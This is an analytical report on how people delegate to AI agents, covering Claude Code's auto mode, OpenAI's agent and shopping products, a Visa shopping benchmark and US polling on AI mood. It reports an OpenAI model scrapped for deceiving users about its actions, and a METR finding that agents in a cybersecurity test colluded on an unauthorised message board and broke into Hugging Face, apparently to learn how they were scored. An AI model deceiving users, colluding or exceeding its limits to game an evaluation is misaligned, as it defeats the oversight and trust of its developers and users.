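Some users were already bypassing approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed actions without review. Some did so to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. These reports can't show how often unreviewed actions cause damage, but they do show that people can respond to an exhausting safeguard by removing it. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of Claude Code sessions began with permission checks turned off.

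Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle course between asking users to approve every action and never asking them. A separate AI model screens the agent's actions, allowing routine ones and blocking those it classifies as risky. After a block, Claude looks for another way to do the job or asks the user. In the experiment with dangerous commands, the screening blocked 89 per cent of them, but the comparison was with paid testers who mostly weren't paying attention. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

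In August auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. People can still choose to approve actions themselves, as Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains.

Commentators mostly favoured the purpose of auto mode but were more cautious about its safety claims. Independent developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is a better solution, but wanted more independent confirmation of how well it protects people. Practitioners quoted in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* were divided. One was delighted that they could walk away from the computer, while another pointed out that the AI now approves actions as well as taking them, although most companies' rules still name a human as the approver.

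In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the user keeps formal authority, since they can still change the settings or stop the work. But much of the real authority over individual steps passes to the screening model and to Anthropic, which writes the model's standard rules. This is a significant change for users who had been reading the approval requests, though it may matter little to those who hadn't.

Auto mode is a clear example of a company changing a product in response to what users did. But its popularity won't show what they wanted, because it suits both people who trust the agent and people who are tired of clicking, and many others will keep it only because it is the default.

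### Programmers and everyone else

Programmers are unusually well placed to let an agent act, because they can run its code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and restore that version if the new one fails. Anthropic makes this point about its own findings and adds that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it. Software accounted for nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's wider sample of business use, which helps explain why only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible.

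The requests differ too. A programmer might get 100 in an afternoon, and reading each for 15 seconds would take 25 minutes. If that catches only one mistake that would have taken ten minutes to undo, the reading isn't worth it. A traveller gets one request, to pay $280 for a particular flight, and can check it in a minute before buying a ticket that may not be refundable. The traveller's request is also in plain language, whereas a programming agent may show a command that most people couldn't judge. The traveller therefore has good reason to keep approving each step, even with the same trust in AI as the programmer.

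The 40 per cent figure for auto-approve therefore poorly predicts how many people will let an assistant spend their money unsupervised. The tendency to stop reading frequent requests is more likely to carry over to other tasks, since researchers have also found it with computer security warnings. It would matter most for someone whose assistant answers dozens of emails a day, because they would face almost as many requests as a programmer and could not take back a sent reply.

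## Consumer agents that lost users and agents that gained them

While a programmer who is tired of approving each step can change a setting, someone who sees no use for a consumer agent can stop opening it. OpenAI's products give some idea of how many people stop. Respondents to shopping surveys answer questions about imaginary agents, but people who use a real product spend their own time and sometimes money on it. A product's success also depends on its speed, price, name and partners, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that people dislike delegating.

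### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent to paying subscribers in July 2025. The agent worked through its own browser and could build a financial model or buy the ingredients for a dinner party. OpenAI designed it to ask permission before making a purchase or taking other actions with real consequences. For shopping, this put it at the third of the five steps in the flight example, where the assistant acts after the user approves.

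According to The Information, a technology news site, four million paying subscribers used the agent each week at its peak, around the time of the launch. That was about 11 per cent of ChatGPT's 35 million weekly paying users. A few months later, fewer than one million paying subscribers were using the agent. OpenAI halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

The agent also missed an internal goal of reaching 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, but the decline is more informative. ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users at the time, so the goal would have required 68 million, almost twice the number of paying users. If the goal referred only to paying users, the agent met it at launch, but its share of them then fell to under 3 per cent.

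A person with knowledge of the project told The Information that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose browser agent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that some didn't know it existed, that it had problems with speed, reliability and security, and that its name was confusing because other parts of ChatGPT could already act. Low awareness can explain why few people tried the agent, but not why three-quarters of its users left. Its unclear purpose and poor performance explain the loss better, as does the tendency of people to try any new product out of curiosity and stop after a week or two.

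A slow agent can lose users who don't mind delegating. Suppose ordering groceries takes a person 20 minutes, worth $10. If they have to watch the agent for 15 minutes, that takes up $7.50 of their time. If one order in four goes wrong and they have to redo it by hand, that takes up another $2.50 on average, so the agent saves them nothing.

OpenAI turned to specialised agents with a more obvious purpose, such as Shopping Research, which recommends products. This returned shoppers to the first step, advice. The reports don't mention users who left because the agent had too much control, but they rely heavily on one insider, and such users may not have told anyone why they left.

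### Buying inside ChatGPT

Instant Checkout, which OpenAI launched in the United States in September 2025, left even more to the shopper. In an example from Fortune (2025), a shopper asks for hiking boots under $150 and ChatGPT suggests some. If the seller takes part, the shopper can click "Buy" and confirm the order, delivery and payment without leaving the chat. Because the shopper chooses the boots and places the order, this is roughly the second step, in which the assistant prepares a purchase.

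People used ChatGPT to research products but seldom bought them there. *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout*, by the trade publication Modern Retail (2026), reports that Etsy, an online marketplace, did not see many sales. Walmart shoppers were about a third as likely to buy products sold inside the chatbot as products that required clicking through to Walmart's website.

Few sellers took part. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch* reports that only about a dozen merchants on Shopify, which provides software for online shops, were selling through AI tools in March 2026. That would hold down total sales, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Etsy alone offered millions of items and Walmart's comparison covers only products that people could buy. The products in the two groups may have differed, but a threefold gap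 suggests a problem with the checkout itself.

Walmart's Daniel Danker said customers feared receiving five boxes when they wanted everything in one. Some already had other items in their Walmart basket and didn't want to pay for one item separately. An executive at another large retailer said the feature needed coupons, loyalty points, up-to-date stock information and in-store pickup, none of which has much to do with trust in AI.

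Retailers also had reasons to prefer a different arrangement. Marshal Cohen, a retail adviser at the research firm Circana, told Modern Retail that shops want to show customers other products instead of just supplying the item an AI has found. They may therefore have been slow to make Instant Checkout work well. Some also have their own assistants to promote. Wahba cites an estimate by the consulting firm Kearney that Amazon's assistant supported $12 billion in additional sales in a year, about 2 per cent of the company's business.

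In March 2026, OpenAI moved purchases into apps that retailers run inside ChatGPT, saying the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't given merchants enough flexibility. Some of these apps, including Instacart's and Lowe's, send customers to the retailer's website to pay. The move changed who runs the checkout but not the shopper's authority over the purchase.

The failure of Instant Checkout is weak evidence about whether people want an assistant that buys things on its own. Instant Checkout saved only a few clicks, because the shopper still had to choose the product and confirm the order. An agent that notices when the household is low on batteries and orders more would spare the shopper the whole job, so someone could reasonably want it even if they found Instant Checkout useless.

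### The agents that gained users

Codex had the opposite experience. On 9 July 2026 OpenAI added ChatGPT Work, which divides a job into steps and can spend hours producing spreadsheets, presentations and documents. It can connect to services such as Slack and Google Drive, run tasks on a schedule and operate desktop software.

OpenAI announced the early figures for Codex in *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The July figures below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and the September figure comes from the Chinese news site Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

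| Date | Product | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 4 million (paying users only) |
| A few months later | ChatGPT agent | Under 1 million (paying users only) |
| February 2026 | Codex | Under 1 million |
| Early June 2026 | Codex | Over 5 million |
| Mid-July 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | About 8 million |
| 21 July 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 10 million |
| Late September 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million |

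The September figure is much better evidence of lasting interest than the ten million in July, which came within two weeks of ChatGPT Work's launch. ChatGPT agent's use had peaked at launch, and it was probably already losing users by about the age ChatGPT Work had reached in September. But a weekly total doesn't measure how many people come back, so the thirty-five million could include many who tried ChatGPT Work once that week and were replaced by others the next.

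According to the same announcement, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If everyone who used the two agents was among them, about 2.9 per cent of ChatGPT's users used one in a given week, compared with 0.6 per cent for ChatGPT agent at its peak. This is a large increase, but the new products would also have missed a target of 10 per cent.

Many of the users were programmers, who can check and undo an agent's work more easily than most people can. In June, about 20 per cent of Codex's users, roughly a million people, were "knowledge workers", OpenAI's term for people who mainly produce things like reports and contracts. Their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. Johnston and colleagues also found that growth in the first half of 2026 was fastest outside software development.

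OpenAI's own decisions contributed to the growth. It opened ChatGPT Work to its cheaper Plus plan within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeatedly reset the agents' usage limits. The launch also coincided with the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, and use of the agents rose about 2.5 times in the following week. Because these changes came together, it isn't possible to tell from the totals how much each contributed.

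A new desire to delegate is a less likely explanation, as it was for the sudden change among OpenAI's own staff. ChatGPT agent could already build a financial model in 2025, which is the kind of job people now give ChatGPT Work. Since then, the AI models have improved a great deal and OpenAI has given the product a clearer purpose. Employers also pay for many of these accounts and may encourage staff to use them.

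A finished spreadsheet is closest to the second step in the flight example, though the fit isn't perfect, because the agent prepares something that a person can check before relying on it or sending it to anyone. ChatGPT Work can go further when it operates other software, but its user count doesn't show how often people let it. The growth therefore shows strong demand for handing over work, but it is much weaker evidence of demand for handing over final decisions.

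### OpenClaw and the always-on assistants

OpenClaw comes closest to acting freely. In the Virginia Tech study, it emailed a professor without showing the student the message first. The programmer Peter Steinberger created it and released it as free, open-source software. People install it on their own computers and give it instructions through ordinary messaging apps. It spread quickly among enthusiasts in early 2026, and OpenAI hired Steinberger that February to work on personal agents.

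With enough access, OpenClaw can reach the fourth or fifth step, depending on how its owner sets it up. Some people evidently want this badly enough to install the software themselves and give it access to their email and files. But the effort of installing it puts off almost everyone who isn't technically confident and fairly relaxed about risk. Since people run their own copies, OpenClaw has no weekly user count like OpenAI's. The number of programmers who bookmark its code measures curiosity more than use.

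Companies have since built easier versions. OpenAI launched its own, called dots, on 29 September 2026. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, connects to more than 4,000 apps, and can keep working after its user leaves. A dot asks for approval before sensitive actions.

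A dot can therefore take more initiative than ChatGPT agent without having more authority over the result. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television whose price drops by $300 a few weeks after someone buys it. The dot notices the drop without being asked, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

People who don't watch an agent work also depend on what it reports about that work. The day before OpenAI launched dots, it announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had done. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says executives assured users that dots would run on the better-behaved GPT-6 Astra. It is easy to understand why even people who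 would happily give up the work might want to approve an agent's important actions.

OpenAI first offered dots only on its more expensive plans and extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. Their popularity is hard to judge so early. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free and may reach a broader public sooner. Meta plans to pay for Muse by taking a share of transactions, which will give the company a reason to encourage people to buy things through the agent.

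### A wallet that still asks

The partnership OpenAI and Visa announced in June 2026 seemed to aim for the fourth step, buying within limits. Users would cap the agent's spending, set the amount above which it had to ask them, and restrict where it could shop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. But Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) reported that the two companies didn't yet know exactly what users would see.

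ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI released on 13 November, is more cautious. An agent can put together a purchase, but the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint. Every purchase requires this check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Wallet is therefore at the third step, although Wahba describes it as paying within limits the customer sets.

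In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), OpenAI says it expects users eventually to approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, categories or time periods. OpenAI hasn't explained why it began by requiring approval for each purchase. It may have been responding to shoppers' caution, but fraud, mistaken purchases and disputes over who pays for them would be enough reason on their own.

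Wallet also addresses some of Instant Checkout's problems. It gives the agent a payment token, a substitute for the card number, which shops can accept through their existing systems. The agent can therefore pay at a shop that has built nothing for ChatGPT, as long as the shop doesn't block it. The shopper should also be able to buy several items in one order, which would avoid the five boxes.

However, many sellers block agents. Amazon moved to keep Muse off its site almost immediately, and United Airlines announced its restrictions the week Wallet launched. Other shops are hard for agents to use. Visa estimates that only 15 per cent of merchants have product catalogues that agents can discover.

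Wallet's first sales figures will be weak evidence about ordinary shoppers, because OpenAI initially offered Wallet only to Americans on its Pro plan who were using dots. If OpenAI adds spending limits, it could see how many people who already approve purchases stop doing so, what limit they set, and whether they keep that limit after the agent makes a mistake. Those choices would be much better evidence about the fourth step than anything from Instant Checkout.

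### Were shoppers right not to trust the agents?

People may refuse to let an agent shop for them because they like choosing, or because they correctly expect it to choose badly. A test that Visa (2026) published in November helps separate these reasons. Twenty-two AI models from 12 developers each attempted 15 shopping tasks three times. The tasks included buying a television, a laptop and a personal care appliance.

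Another AI played the shopper, who had a list of needs but mentioned only some of them. A shopper looking for a television might mention a brand that a relative had recommended but not the budget or the child's games console. To pass, the model had to ask enough questions to uncover every requirement, so a lucky guess counted as a failure. It then had to buy a suitable product, or buy nothing if none was suitable.

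The models passed 57.2 per cent of attempts. The best passed 37 out of 45 (82.2 per cent), and the worst passed 13. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that models from Google and Meta shared first place, Claude came third with 76 per cent, and an OpenAI model came sixth with 64 per cent. The five models that uncovered the most hidden needs passed 70.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 44.4 per cent for the five that uncovered the fewest. Poor questioning therefore seems to account for many of the failures.

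Models often failed a task they had previously passed. They succeeded on all three attempts in only 34.2 per cent of cases. If every attempt had the same 57.2 per cent chance of success, all three would have succeeded about 19 per cent of the time, so some models must have been fairly dependable on some tasks. But a shopper can't easily tell in advance which models will be dependable on which tasks.

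About 54 per cent of the failed attempts, or 23 per cent of all attempts, ended in a purchase. Some of those products may have suited the shopper, because a model that bought the right television without asking enough questions was still counted as failing. The rate of bad purchases was therefore at most about 23 per cent. In the remaining failures, the agent bought nothing, which wasted the shopper's time but not their money.

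The delegation rule shows what such an error rate means for a buyer. Suppose an agent saves someone $60 worth of time choosing a $600 television. If it picks the wrong one and the buyer can't return it, they lose $300 rather than the full price, because the television is still worth something to them. As in the flight example, supervision costs $4, and the buyer would pay $5 to make the choice themselves.

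| Agent and returns | Chance of a bad purchase | Expected loss | Total cost | Worth delegating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agent, no returns | 23% | $69 | $78 | No |
| Best agent, no returns | about 10% | $29 | $38 | Yes |
| Average agent, free returns with $50 of trouble | 23% | $12 | $21 | Yes |

The 10 per cent figure for the best agent assumes that its failures ended in a purchase as often as other agents' failures did. With the average agent and no right of return, the buyer should refuse to delegate even if they place no value on choosing for themselves, because the expected loss is greater than the value of the time saved. With free returns or the best agent, quality alone wouldn't justify refusing. The buyer would need to value choosing much more highly, or not know which agent to trust.

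Approving each purchase first is well worth the effort at these error rates. If a shopper catches half of the average agent's mistakes with three dollars' worth of attention, they prevent almost $35 of expected losses. This supports OpenAI's decision to make Wallet require approval each time, and it suggests that the shoppers who told pollsters they wanted to approve every purchase had good reason to. Approval doesn't help, though, if the shopper forgot to mention the games console and still doesn't think of it when reviewing the final details.

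Televisions are also harder to buy than most things. Someone who reorders the same dishwasher tablets has no hidden needs for an agent to uncover, so the average agent would probably do far better at that task. The test used simulated shoppers and left out the checkout, where an agent could make other mistakes, such as ordering twice. Visa has the same commercial interest in this test as in its surveys.

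The quality of agents in autumn 2026 mostly justified shoppers' reluctance to let them buy complicated products unsupervised. That reluctance was probably even more justified a year earlier, since the more advanced models did better in Visa's test. But shoppers didn't necessarily estimate the error rate and act on it. The experiments on control suggest that some would probably have refused even a perfect agent.

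However, the agents' poor judgement can't explain Instant Checkout's failure. Shoppers chose their own products and confirmed each order, so a bad recommendation did them no harm unless they accepted it. Awkward baskets, missing discounts and a shortage of sellers are better explanations. For ChatGPT agent, slow and unreliable work and an unclear purpose were probably more important. Weak demand for autonomy may have contributed to both failures, but the other problems are enough to explain them.

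### The first results from the 2026 holiday season

In late 2025, Visa expected millions of consumers to use agents to complete purchases by the 2026 holiday season, according to FinTech Global's *Visa pilots prove secure AI-driven payments are ready for mainstream use*. The first sales figures show that many people got advice from AI, but give little evidence of whether agents bought anything.

Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) covers the Monday after Thanksgiving, the biggest day of the year for online shopping in the United States. Visits to retail sites from AI tools were 91 per cent higher than on the same day in 2025. Adobe counted people who clicked on a link, so the typical visitor had asked a chatbot about a product and then gone to the retailer's site themselves.

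Visits from AI tools were also 1,373 per cent higher than two years earlier, which implies growth of about 670 per cent in the first year and 91 per cent in the second. The growth rate fell, but the number of visits added each year was almost the same. For every 100 visits in 2024, there were about 770 in 2025 and 1,470 in 2026.

Adobe found that visitors from AI tools were 72 per cent more likely to buy than other visitors, up from 17 per cent in 2025, and brought in about twice as much revenue per visit. The recommendations may have improved, but people who click through from a chatbot have also often finished comparing products and are ready to buy. Adobe's figures don't separate these explanations. They fit Walmart's experience with Instant Checkout, where people bought more readily on Walmart's site than in the chat.

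The amounts are still small. AI assistants account for less than 1 per cent of retailers' web traffic, according to an analysis by the consulting firm Bain that Wahba cites. If that was also true on Cyber Monday, and each visit from an assistant was worth twice as much as other visits, those visits would have produced at most about 2 per cent of online sales, or some $300 million. People made most or all of those purchases themselves.

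Visits rose even though fewer Americans planned to use AI for holiday shopping than in 2025, according to Bank of America. Perhaps a smaller group is using AI much more often, or people are following chatbots' links without planning to.

Adobe's count might not include purchases that agents made on their own, since no person clicks on a link. Target's chief executive, Michael Fiddelke, told analysts in November that agents accounted for only a small amount of the company's sales. Consumers also had little to try. In June, EMARKETER's *Visa will power agentic card payments on ChatGPT* described shopping by agents as largely unavailable to them, and by Cyber Monday OpenAI's Wallet had been open to a small group of subscribers for just over two weeks. If Visa's millions of agent shoppers didn't appear, the limited choice of shopping agents could explain that at least as well as a lack of interest.

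## Whether public mood changes what people delegate

During 2026 Americans became more negative about AI on several measures, but more of them used it. The holiday shopping figures were a small example, since visits to shops from AI tools rose while fewer people planned to use AI for gifts. If public mood decided how much people delegate, use should mostly fall as worry rises.

Public mood here means general attitudes to AI as measured by polls, such as whether people expect it to do more harm than good. It differs from trust in a product, which is a belief about how well and how honestly one assistant will work, and from willingness to delegate, which concerns a particular task. The traveller to Denver could believe that AI will destroy millions of jobs, trust an assistant to find the cheapest flight, and still refuse to let it pay. Someone else might be delighted that AI could help cure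 cancer but have no tasks they want to give it.

Trusting an AI company's products is different from trusting the company to decide how AI is developed and used, though poll results are often quoted as if the two were the same. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans through YouGov in November and December 2025, and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make those decisions. That was the lowest figure for any institution in the survey, below the federal government (20 per cent) and far below independent experts (43 per cent). The question was about who should have power over the technology, so the figures don't measure trust in the companies' products.

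About 6 per cent of the people in Anthropic's survey used AI every day both at work and in private life. They wanted the government involved in AI about as much as respondents overall (74 per cent, compared with 71 per cent), so people can use AI heavily and still want outside control of the industry. But they also trusted AI companies more than the public did. Trust in a company and use of its products are probably related, but knowing one isn't enough to infer the other.

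### Mood and use since 2021

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks a random panel of American adults how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. The concern and excitement figures below come from its report *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), and the ChatGPT figures come from another Pew report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

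| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | – |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | – |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when fewer than one in five adults had tried ChatGPT. It then stayed within two points while the share who had used ChatGPT more than doubled. An improving mood therefore can't explain the growth in use, which happened despite persistent concern.

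Pew changed its wording slightly between surveys. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) notes that Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021. In 2026, Pew also broadened its ChatGPT question to include other chatbots. Neither change affects the figures for concern from 2023 to 2026, which stayed flat.

Although the average stayed flat, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 per cent in 2024 to 55 per cent in 2026, while concern fell among people aged 50 to 64. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, so the group whose concern rose most also uses AI a lot.

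Other pollsters found a sharper decline in the past year or so. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Gallup asked a similar question in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), with "equal amounts" as a middle answer. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measured trust in AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* recorded emotions, including anger, in a large online sample that was weighted but not random. For use at work, the best series is another from Gallup, reported in *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026).

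| Measure of mood | Change in mood | Change in use over a similar period |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | 44% to 55%, April 2025 to March 2026 | Used AI for research: 37% to 51% (same polls) |
| More harm than good (Gallup) | 31% to 39%, 2025 to May 2026 | Use AI at work: 40% to 52%, second quarter of 2025 to second quarter of 2026 (Kemp) |
| Do not trust AI at all (Morning Consult) | 27% to 36%, August 2025 to May 2026 | – |
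| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% to 30%, late 2024 to summer 2026 | Have used a major AI tool: 50% to 72% (same surveys) |

Part of the rise in Quinnipiac's figure came from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 per cent, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by only four points. Use for research rose by 14 points even though the proportion who thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time barely changed, at 22 and then 21 per cent.

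Gallup's series is the most useful of these because public mood changed direction during it. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent. Use at work grew from 21 per cent in 2023, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), to 40 per cent two years later. It then grew slightly faster, by 12 points, in the year opinion turned. If mood strongly affected use, growth should have slowed.

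All of this concerns use, and most use is asking for information or help with writing. There is less evidence about delegation, but it points the same way. The share of individual Codex users who gave it jobs of eight hours or more rose twelvefold between December 2025 and May 2026, while the polls were getting worse. But Codex users are a small, enthusiastic group, and many aren't American, so their mood may not have worsened.

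### How worry and use can rise together

People may be more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. Gottfried and colleagues report that in a February 2026 Pew survey, 40 per cent of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16 per cent expected a positive one. When asked about the effect on themselves, 31 per cent expected it to be negative and 23 per cent positive. Thirty per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5 per cent said they hurt it. Since about half of adults use chatbots, roughly six in ten users see a benefit.

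The same split appears in views about jobs. Seventy per cent of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 per cent of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete.

Refusing to use AI also does little to prevent what people fear. An office worker who thinks AI will wipe out office jobs doesn't save any by writing a report without it, and may fall behind colleagues who use it. A general worry about society doesn't directly affect any term in the delegation rule, so it changes what people delegate only if it makes them trust the assistant less or feel that using AI at all is wrong. Some people do seem to feel it's wrong, such as those who gave Bank of America personal or ethical reasons for not using AI for their holiday shopping.

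However, the gap between personal benefit and social harm is only a partial explanation. Quinnipiac asked specifically about people's day-to-day lives, and a majority still expected AI to do more harm than good. Respondents may have been thinking of scams, electricity bills or their children's homework rather than their own chatbot, but we can't tell from their answers.

Another possibility is that the people who worry about AI are different from those who use it. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a random panel of American adults, grouped by how often they had used AI in the past month. In June and July 2026, 54 per cent of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40 per cent of light users and 29 per cent of heavy users. In Anthropic's survey, 70 per cent of non-users worried about AI causing job losses, compared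 with 54 per cent of people who used AI at work every day.

Most people in the country who worry about AI also use it. Non-users are more negative, but they made up only 21 per cent of Annenberg's sample, and leaving them out would lower the share expecting a negative impact from 39 to about 35 per cent. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of daily users said they were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults.

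Some of them may have little choice. Thirty-one per cent of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires AI, while 44 per cent said they use it for work. If everyone whose job requires AI uses it, up to seven in ten people who use AI at work are required to. Employers are also adopting AI quickly. According to Kemp, the share of employees who said their organisation had brought in AI tools rose from 41 to 47 per cent in one quarter of 2026.

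Employers' requirements can't be the main reason for the growth, because private use grew faster. It rose from 45 to 68 per cent between late 2024 and summer 2026, while use at work rose from 32 to 44 per cent. Many people whose jobs require AI would presumably use it anyway. But when an employer requires it, use at work is not evidence of what the worker would like to delegate, and a worker can become angrier about AI while using it more.

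*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), an AP-NORC poll from late September, found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. But in Annenberg's summer survey, 33 per cent of Democrats and 34 per cent of Republicans had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Any effect of mood on use would have to be small or be cancelled out by other differences between the parties' supporters, such as age, education and occupation.

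### Asking the same people twice

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to see whether those who became more worried also cut back, which national averages can't show. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 adults twice in 2026, first in February or March and again between 16 June and 19 July.

The results reverse the usual pattern. The share who used AI almost every day fell from 22 to 16 per cent, and the share who hadn't used it at all in the past month rose from 16 to 21 per cent. Mood barely changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42 per cent to 39 per cent in the summer, a difference that could be due to chance.

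Annenberg didn't test whether the fall in use was statistically significant. A rough calculation that treats the waves as two separate samples and allows for the weighting gives a standard error of about two points, so a six-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance. The summer holidays may explain some of it, since the question was about the past month and near-daily use among people under 30 dropped from 25 to 14 per cent. But it also dropped from 17 to 11 per cent among people aged 65 and over, few of whom are students. Some respondents may also have changed their minds about what counts as "interacting" with AI. The fall conflicts with Gallup's figures for work, and one panel over four months isn't enough to overturn the longer series. But the panel does show that use can change a good deal without any change in general mood.

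Opposition to new data centres near respondents' homes, meanwhile, rose from 49 to 61 per cent, so people can turn sharply against one part of the AI industry without becoming more pessimistic about AI as a whole. Anyone who measured public mood by opposition to data centres would conclude that mood had worsened and use had fallen with it, but answers to the broader question show no such link.

The panel also shows how easily a comparison of users and non-users can mislead. Between the two waves, the share expecting harm rose from 46 to 54 per cent among non-users and fell from 34 to 29 per cent among heavy users. The gap may have widened because people switched groups rather than because opinions polarised, since Annenberg regrouped people by their AI use in each wave. If a few disillusioned heavy users gave up AI, the share expecting harm would rise among non-users and fall among heavy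 users, even if nobody changed their opinion.

A better analysis would check whether use fell more among people whose expectations worsened than among others. People's answers changed enough to study this, since the correlation between the two waves was only 0.64 for expectations and 0.66 for use. Some of that change comes from careless or uncertain answering. Annenberg published the changes in each measure but not the relation between them.

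Even that analysis would not show whether expecting harm makes people use AI less or using AI less makes them expect harm. People who stop using AI for another reason may then hear about it only in the news and become more pessimistic. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving a random half of the participants a true story about an AI failure and the rest a story about something else, then offering everyone a real task to delegate. It would help to include one failure story about the assistant on offer and another about an unrelated system. The people who abandoned a forecasting model after seeing its mistakes had learned something about that particular tool. News about AI in general might have much less effect, just as general attitude had no clear effect on the tasks Wheeler's respondents wanted to delegate after accounting for trust in the agent.

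### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

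This incident gives people a strong reason to be wary of delegating to AI agents, because the agents exceeded the limits set by their developer, which also sells agents to the public. But it happened in a test of hacking ability, and a customer who wants a spreadsheet might reasonably think it irrelevant. If alarming news changes what people delegate, some sign of it should appear between the spring and the autumn.

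| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who think AI is advancing or developing too quickly | 63%, February (Gottfried and colleagues) | 64%, September (Labow) |
| Adults comfortable with AI comparing prices (Visa and Morning Consult) | 58%, January–February | 61%, October |
| Americans not planning to use AI for holiday shopping (Bank of America) | 49%, 2025 season | 72%, 2026 season |
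| Weekly users of Codex and ChatGPT Work (OpenAI) | Over 10 million, 21 July | Over 35 million, late September |

The "before" figure for OpenAI's agents is from the month of the break-in, because ChatGPT Work was new. Most people could not yet have read METR's account. By late September, when they could have, weekly use had more than tripled. These figures show no sign of users leaving the company's agents in large numbers.

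The polls on the speed of AI also suggest little change in mood, but the comparison is weak because different organisations asked the questions. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer and 16 per cent chose it. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent said AI was moving too fast, with almost nobody undecided. Comparing YouGov's May figure with AP-NORC's September one would make it look as if the break-in had calmed people. Sampling error could also easily hide a true change of less than about four points, since each poll has a margin of about three points.

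Worry about AI may have increased in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, described concern as increasing fast. According to Roser, 73 per cent of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll that month were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But a single poll result can't show a change, and several measures of mood had been getting worse since well before July. Comparing only spring with autumn would make the break-in seem to have caused a decline that had already begun.

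Bank of America's figure is the only large change in the direction we would expect from a backlash. But it covers a whole year and concerns plans to use AI for gifts, which mostly means getting advice. The objections people gave could all have grown even if no respondent had heard of Hugging Face.

The growth in OpenAI's agents can't prove that the break-in had no effect, either. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and a new model that same month, and made the agents available to more people. Without the break-in, these changes might have brought the agents to 40 million weekly users by late September instead of 35 million. The break-in would then have reduced the total by five million, even though it still rose by 25 million. We can't tell from the weekly totals whether this happened or the break-in had no effect, because they only count the users the agents actually had.

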